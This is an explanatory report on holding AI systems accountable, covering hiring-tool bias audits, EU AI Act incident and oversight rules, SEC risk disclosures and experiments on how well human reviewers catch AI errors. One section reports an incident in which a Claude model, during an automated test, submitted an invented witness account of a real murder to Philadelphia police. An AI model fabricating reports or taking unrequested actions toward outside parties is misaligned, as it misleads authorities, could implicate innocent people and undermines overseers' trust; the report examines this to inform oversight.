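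Safeguards can lower a system's level. For example, a system that scores 55 per cent of the available risk points is at level III. If the department also earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, the formula cuts the risk score by 15 per cent, to about 47 per cent. That puts the system at level II, where software may decide alone. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the department scores its own answers, and near a boundary a few generous answers could let software decide without a human. Publishing the answers at least lets outsiders challenge them.

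Registers let people discover that a system exists. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, developers will have to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. The applicant could then look up the CV tool, but the database wouldn't show that the supermarket uses it, because private deployers don't have to register.

Self-reporting is the other weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office said its latest annual list included a record number of tools. Agencies could be using more AI or reporting it better, and only an independent check could show which. The problem was worse in Britain, where the *Guardian* found in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had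 registered an AI system since the government announced that registration would be mandatory.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year, and they must publish the results and notify candidates. The audit checks for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them.

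The law's measure of bias is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 108 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 22 | 22% | 0.73 |

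If the auditor compared only women with men, the ratio would be 0.88, and comparing only Black with white applicants would give 0.86. Both are above the traditional American warning line of 0.8. The low figure for Black women appears only when the auditor combines race and sex. With 100 people in that group, chance could still explain much of the gap, so a careful auditor would want more data.

For tools that produce scores, the city's rules base the audit on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. This can hide a large gap. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Women then score above the median at about 0.85 times the men's rate. At a cut-off that 5.5 per cent of men pass, only 3.6 per cent of women do, a ratio of about 0.66. A popular employer with a high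 cut-off could publish a reassuring audit of a tool that selects a third fewer women than it would if they passed at the same rate as men.

The returning mother would learn even less from the audit, since it doesn't examine career breaks, age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio, but the law itself sets no consequence for a poor one and doesn't require them to improve it.

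Few employers have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software, and the one that says its recruiters' opinions count equally would need no audit. Outsiders cannot check such claims, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a result the study calls "null compliance".

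Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may in fact treat groups about equally, but employers with worse results also have a strong reason not to publish them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6, however, could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered every report they could find by November 2024, a total of 44 covering 116 audits.

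Enforcement has been as weak as reporting. In the December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

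Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the responsible city agency has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a tougher commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That makes enforcement more likely, but the agency also polices shops, landlords' fees and sick pay, and better inspectors cannot fix the law's definition of a hiring tool. The city could fix it by requiring every employer that uses such software to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it needs none. Failing to file either would then be a violation that anyone could spot.

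### Deadlines for serious incidents

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or reasonably could have, and within set time limits.

| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
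| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. A deployer that notices a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. For hiring tools, these rules will have no practical effect until December 2027.

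Discrimination by the CV tool could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the breach, and in the earlier example no company knew that 1,500 fewer women than men had passed. Incident reporting works much better for a sudden, visible event than for a small bias repeated many thousands of times. The reports also go to authorities, not to the public, so the applicant might never hear of one.

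California's SB 53 sets up a reporting scheme for the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it would not cover the CV tool either.

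### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. The company was running an automated test in which the model generated tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips.

The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a culprit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to or register on a site, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it had not forbidden filling in forms.

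Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not known about the tip, but then found it in their records. It had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published its own account on 9 October.

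Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it, a total delay of 81 days. A rule like Article 73, which allows 15 days from awareness, would not have shortened the delay, because Anthropic reported within that limit. Anthropic was able to reconstruct what had happened from the log, but nobody had read the relevant entry for ten weeks. Software that flagged every form the model submitted could have alerted someone the same night.

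Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia that was partly luck, because a better-placed tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The company has also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

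Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate in most of the cases. Publishing also brought the company a week of bad headlines, which a competitor with the same problem could avoid by saying nothing. This is a strong argument for making such reports compulsory.

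### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must already disclose their material risks in public filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the harm done by AI appears in these filings.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed both before and after, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand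 and whether it did so in its next filing.

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. In one, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered that type of risk. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. No Alphabet filing before or after the incident disclosed that type of harm.

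| Incidents | Number | Company disclosed the type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms, to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 169 | 2% |

Companies had failed to disclose the type of risk in 55 to 64 per cent of incidents involving employment, discrimination or privacy. Companies that had only deployed a system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for those that had only provided it. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of incidents in their filings as events that had happened.

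Disclosure has improved quickly overall. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, the share has fallen only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

The language model that assigned the labels may have introduced some error, though probably not much. Its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents and 0.89 on a sample of 100 passages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The selection of companies matters more because the study leaves out firms that don't file with the SEC. One of these is OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The databases also depend on press coverage, which is skewed towards large, English-speaking companies.

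The 2 per cent figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98 to 58 per cent, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as disclosing damage to public information. But the undisclosed share of system failures stayed at 33 per cent, so there is still a gap, though its size is debatable. The matching was also generous to companies, since a sentence as vague as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosure.

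Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to some harms being more likely than others to cost a company money. A victim of discrimination can sue, but damage to public information affects everyone and gives hardly anyone a legal claim, so investors have little reason to care about it. They argue for "double materiality", under which companies would disclose the harm they do to others as well as the risks to themselves. Alternatively, authorities could impose fines large enough to make investors care.

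The study is good evidence that investor disclosure cannot replace public reporting of social harms. It is weaker evidence for double materiality because it covered only filings, which don't show whether the undisclosed harms cost companies nothing, or whether companies would cause less harm if they had to report it.

### Whether publication changes behaviour

The usual objection to all these instruments is that paperwork replaces prevention. Staff who fill in assessments aren't fixing the product, and extensive records can protect a company that has changed nothing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American judges came to accept the existence of anti-discrimination policies as a sign that employers obeyed the law. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem in cybersecurity. After the SEC's 2011 guidance, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not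 they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became a poorer guide to later breaches.

There is also solid evidence that publishing records can prevent harm. From 2010, American law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, yet Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries fell by about 13 per cent compared with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. Productivity also fell by roughly 1 per cent, which suggests that owners gave up some efficiency to make real changes.

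In early 2018, researchers named three companies and published the error rates of their software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's software misclassified 21 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August, Microsoft's rate was below 2 per cent, and the other two companies had also improved substantially. Amazon's software, which the first test had left out, misclassified 31 per cent of the same group. This pattern is consistent with public embarrassment leading to repairs, though the companies may have tuned their software to a test they knew, and Amazon's earlier rate is unknown.

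In both cases, outsiders could compare named companies on the same number, and the companies could not decide that the exercise didn't apply to them. New York's employers can decide that, and a general warning in a securities filing contains no number to compare. The objection about paperwork is therefore persuasive against open-ended descriptions of risk, but much less persuasive against a short, standard table of results that every company must publish.

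Someone independent must also be able to check the table. Researchers could test the face software because anyone could buy access to it. With a hiring tool, they can send fictitious CVs to employers, but they learn only who gets an interview, not what score the tool gave or whether a recruiter overruled it. To fix this, regulators could give approved researchers direct access to the tool, as the EU already does with the data of large online platforms.

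## What human oversight requires of the person and the organisation

Audits and incident reports mostly reveal an AI system's errors after the harm is done. Human oversight should let someone notice errors and change the outcome while the system is in use. Assigning a person to check the output is not enough, because a recruiter with 300 CVs to check in a morning has little time for each one and will approve most of what the tool suggests.

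### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The supermarket chain could supervise its CV tool in several ways. A recruiter could approve or change every score before the applicant hears anything. A supervisor could let the tool run, watch a dashboard and step in when something looks wrong. Or an analyst could compare the results for different groups of applicants every quarter.

| Form of oversight | Can detect | Will usually miss |
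|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A misread date or an overlooked foreign degree | A small skew that shows only across many applicants |
| Monitoring with the power to intervene | A sudden failure, for example after an update | Single mistakes, and faults present from the first day |
| Reviewing aggregate performance | Steady bias or slow decline | Which applicants the tool wronged |

Suppose a supermarket's screening tool normally passes 90 of 300 applicants, but passes only 20 on the day after an update. That drop is too large to be chance, so a supervisor who sees it on a dashboard should halt the tool. But if the tool has marked down applicants for career breaks since the supermarket bought it, the pass rate will look steady and the dashboard won't reveal the problem.

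Aggregate review can find that kind of bias, but it needs a lot of data. A single employer would need about 1,800 applicants of each sex before the earlier gap between men and women (30 against 27 per cent) reached twice the size that chance typically produces. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a quarter would need four and a half years to collect that many, whereas pooled results from all 500 employers would show the gap within one quarter. Even then, the interviews that women had already lost could not be restored, so aggregate review cannot replace someone who reads an individual CV in time.

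### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. A recruiter who uses hiring software is therefore a final safeguard, and the company that sells the software cannot justify an inaccurate tool by saying that someone will check it.

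The person in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

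For the CV tool, a safe halt would mean that rejection emails stop and people read the applications instead. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If this requirement would be disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for police and border control, where a false match can do the most damage.

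Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is assigned to oversight, but it doesn't show whether that person has time to overrule the software or has ever done so.

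The rule on automation bias is odd because it requires developers to make people aware of a bias that arises largely at the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a software company can comply by putting a warning on the screen, even if the supermarket using its software sets staff a quota of 40 CVs an hour.

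Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A supermarket might satisfy it with a supervisor who watches the dashboard and can stop the tool. Data protection law is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

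Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision depends largely on whether it was based "solely" on automated processing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could cover a CV score that almost entirely determines the outcome, even if a recruiter clicks the final button.

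Britain has loosened its version of this rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations use software alone to make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, including their own legitimate interests. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to pass off a cursory approval as human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about solely automated decisions, let them comment and contest, and provide human intervention on request. A British supermarket can therefore let software reject applicants and have a person step in only when someone complains, so the protection depends more on applicants knowing that they can complain.

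The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states omitted the change.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

None of these laws defines when oversight is effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for oversight that aims to reduce risk, each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Here is what they would mean for the recruiter who reviews the tool's ranking of applicants.

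| Condition | Meaning | How the recruiter could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can change the outcome | The rejection email goes out before the recruiter sees the ranking |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies | The screen shows a score of 57 but not the points lost for a career break |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it through | After 200 similar CVs, the recruiter's attention drifts |
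| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The recruiter's bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

The overseer's causal power has to be real. Sterz and colleagues call a control that makes no difference, such as a broken stop button, a "pseudo-option". An override that works but takes effort is still a real option. If the recruiter has to ring a manager to move someone up the ranking, the recruiter still has the power to do so, though few recruiters will use it often.

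Epistemic access covers what goes into the system as well as what comes out. Suppose the tool misreads a two-column CV and skips six years of work. A recruiter who understands the score can still miss the mistake unless they compare the CV with the data the tool extracted. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 mentions understanding the output but not the input.

The AI Act regulates what people do and contains almost nothing about fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues use hiring to show how intentions can go wrong. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates may also be responsible for preventing unfairness, and these duties conflict if the only remedy is to invite people the tool ranks lower. Making the manager accountable for each decision could help, but it could also backfire if only overrides require a written report, because the manager then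 has a good reason to agree with the tool. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work would encourage fitting intentions, though it acknowledges that design cannot rule out bad ones.

The first three conditions are also the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility, so the definition amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if the supermarket gives the recruiter one minute per CV and hides the reasons for the score, the recruiter is not morally responsible for the mistakes that get through, even if the job description says otherwise. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that legal liability can still differ from moral responsibility.

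The definition is better for diagnosing problems with oversight than for measuring how effective it is. It requires "sufficient" power and knowledge, but what counts as sufficient depends on whether the person can reduce the risk, which is what an inspector would be trying to find out. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. The four conditions would still help an inspector see that training the recruiter is pointless if the rejection email has already gone out.

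### Sharing the work between several overseers

One recruiter cannot meet all these conditions for every kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats oversight as the work of an organisation. It separates the task done with AI from the oversight of that task, and divides the oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

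The framework also breaks the overseer's job into steps that can fail separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. If the recruiter misses the skipped six years because the screen doesn't show the extracted data, the supermarket needs a different screen. If the data is there and the recruiter overlooks it, more time or a warning might help.

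Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring example in which software transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100. Poor sound and unfamiliar accents cause transcription errors, which can lower the score. A tool warns the hiring manager about bad audio and high error rates, and the manager can then ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors the results for different groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is unfair. Both can stop the scoring.

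For the CV tool, the recruiter would look for misread CVs, an analyst at the software company would compare pass rates, and the supermarket's compliance officer would make sure that someone acted on the results. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, however, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They tested the framework on paper for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These tests show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that organisations using it cause less harm.

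### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct the AI system's mistakes but can also spoil its correct outputs. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects) and *f* the false override rate (the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes). The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

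Suppose the CV tool wrongly passes or rejects 5 per cent of applicants, and the recruiter catches 40 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct results. Of 1,000 applicants, the tool gets 50 wrong. The recruiter corrects 20 of these and leaves 30, but also changes 19 of the 950 correct results. As a result, 49 applicants get the wrong outcome, and the error rate falls from 5 to 4.9 per cent.

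| Error rate of the tool | Catch rate | False override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 2.6% |

Doubling the catch rate removes two errors per 100 applicants, and cutting false overrides by three quarters removes about one and a half. The last two rows show that the same recruiter greatly reduces errors when the tool is bad but adds errors when it is very good. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate, and at 1 per cent it must be more than 99 times. As AI systems improve, reviewers therefore have to become much more careful about when they intervene. Experiments are needed to measure how well reviewers perform.

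The catch rate also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 30 of the tool's 50 errors are wrongful rejections and the recruiter opens only the CVs that passed. Even a perfect recruiter could correct at most 20 errors, a catch rate of 40 per cent.

The formula can mislead because it counts all errors equally. If the recruiter mostly reinstates good applicants whom the tool rejected, and the false overrides mostly lead to unnecessary interviews, 49 errors may be far less harmful than the original 50. They may be more harmful if the recruiter's overrides mainly disadvantage people with foreign names. An employer should therefore count wrongful rejections separately and break them down by group.

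Review also takes time. The hours needed each day are the number of cases multiplied by the minutes per case, divided by 60. If the chain receives 1,200 applications a day and a proper reading takes five minutes, it needs 100 hours of review a day. Four recruiters who can each spend six hours reading provide 24 hours, or 72 seconds per CV. The chain would need 17 recruiters. At the rates in the first row of the table, they would correct 24 errors a day and add about 23, so the chain would be paying for 100 hours of work to reduce the day's errors by roughly one.

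A company that does this calculation before buying the tool can hire more people, review fewer cases or decide not to use the tool. If it never does the calculation, its four recruiters will probably end up approving cases without reviewing them properly.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ineffective review may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a bad system. Green studied 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. He found that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the people who chose those systems to the people who operate them.

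*State v. Loomis* illustrates the first danger, because judges' discretion made risk-assessment software acceptable to the court without making it more accurate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it must not change any.

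His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but senior officers had chosen to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

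Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking whether a driver has a valid licence needs little judgement, so reliable software could do most of it. Judging how six years at home affect someone's ability to run a shop needs much more, so people should make that decision without the software unless tests show that it helps them.

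The agency would also have to run experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm, first with lay participants and then with the professionals who would use it. These would provide estimates of *c* and *f* before the algorithm affected anyone's job or benefits. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

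The proposal requires a test that existing human decisions have never had to pass, and Green gives too little weight to the harm that delay can cause. If recruiters working alone make mistakes in 12 per cent of cases and the tool with review makes them in 5 per cent, every month of delay harms applicants. A fair test would compare the new arrangement with the current one, not with perfection. The proposal also suits public bodies better than a supermarket, which has no council to approve its software. A works council or a regulator could do part of this. But Green is right that whichever organisation chooses the system should have to produce the evidence, because the recruiter can change neither the system nor the number of CVs.

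Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy, and Green himself sets out much of this case. People often find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, and fixed rules cannot respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw. Automated decisions can also deny due process to people who get no notice and no real chance to challenge the result. On this view, the woman returning to work after six years deserves a hearing from someone who can understand her explanation and change the decision, even if such hearings leave the overall error rate at 4.9 per cent.

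This is a good argument for a right to contest decisions, but a poor one for having a recruiter approve 1,200 scores a day, because glancing at a CV for 72 seconds does not treat the applicant with more dignity. Proper hearings on request would take far less time. If 840 of the 1,200 applicants are rejected and 2 per cent of them ask for a review, recruiters would have about 17 cases a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take less than six hours in total, which the chain's four recruiters could easily manage.

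Green objects that such a right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. The supermarket could reduce that burden by explaining the tool's role and the main reasons for the score in the rejection email, and by including a link to request a review. It would still need aggregate checks for the applicants who never use the link.

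## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

A recruiter who checks an AI tool's scores reduces errors only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know in advance which advice is wrong or biased. In most of these experiments, people accept a large share of the bad advice, although results vary widely. In one experiment with radiologists, the least experienced group accepted four out of five wrong suggestions, and the most experienced group accepted just over half.

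### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested professionals who make hiring or lending decisions at work. In the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

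The researchers built two kinds of software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Each professional judged 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair version and 477 with the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software could lead them to discriminate.

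Despite the warning, participants followed the generic software as often as others followed the fair one. But even when either program rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance.

This weak influence still changed who got the job or loan. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. They no longer favoured women when they used the fair software, and they favoured men when they used the generic version. The fair software did not remove the bias by nationality.

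EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre's own summary, correctly concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. But it omits how little participants relied on either version of the software, so readers could easily assume that they usually followed its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the opposite problem, "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from software. Most participants would have earned more by consistently following either version.

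The payments also make it harder to say what counts as an error. The generic software predicted performance with about 91 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair software, although both figures are probably too high because the researchers had no separate test data. A recruiter who overruled the generic software to be fairer could therefore have lost money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

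An American experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions from the 528 who provided usable data. The decisions covered 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was unsuitable. Names and student societies on the CVs indicated race.

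Participants first chose without AI. They then saw a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased set of simulated recommendations, in random order. The moderate level of bias came from tests of real language models. Since participants had to pick three people, their choices usually contained a majority from one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
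|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, is quoted in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* as saying that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But in the table, participants agreed with the AI nine times in ten even when it recommended every white candidate and no others. Some people said afterwards that the recommendations had been poor or unimportant, yet severe bias towards non-white candidates still changed their choices substantially.

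The experiment doesn't show that participants would have followed the AI in rejecting a better candidate for a worse one, because the four suitable candidates were equally good. Participants may have used the AI's recommendation to break a tie. They also saw each level of bias only once, so they couldn't have spotted a moderate skew. A recruiter who sees one employer's applications is often in a similar position.

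HRD also reports, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The order of the tasks had some effect overall, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

Experiments on bias usually compare people with AI to people without it. A company deciding whether to pay for reviewers also needs to know how well the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

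On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate (*g* = −0.23).

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues, whose work the analysis includes, found both patterns with the same experimental design.

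| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |

In the hotel review task, people changed the AI's correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to doubt the AI. If so, improving the AI without improving the reviewers will move more tasks from the first row to the second.

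These averages are weaker evidence against oversight than they may seem. The experiments mostly used older AI and artificial tasks, and they measured overall performance. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop the most damaging mistakes.

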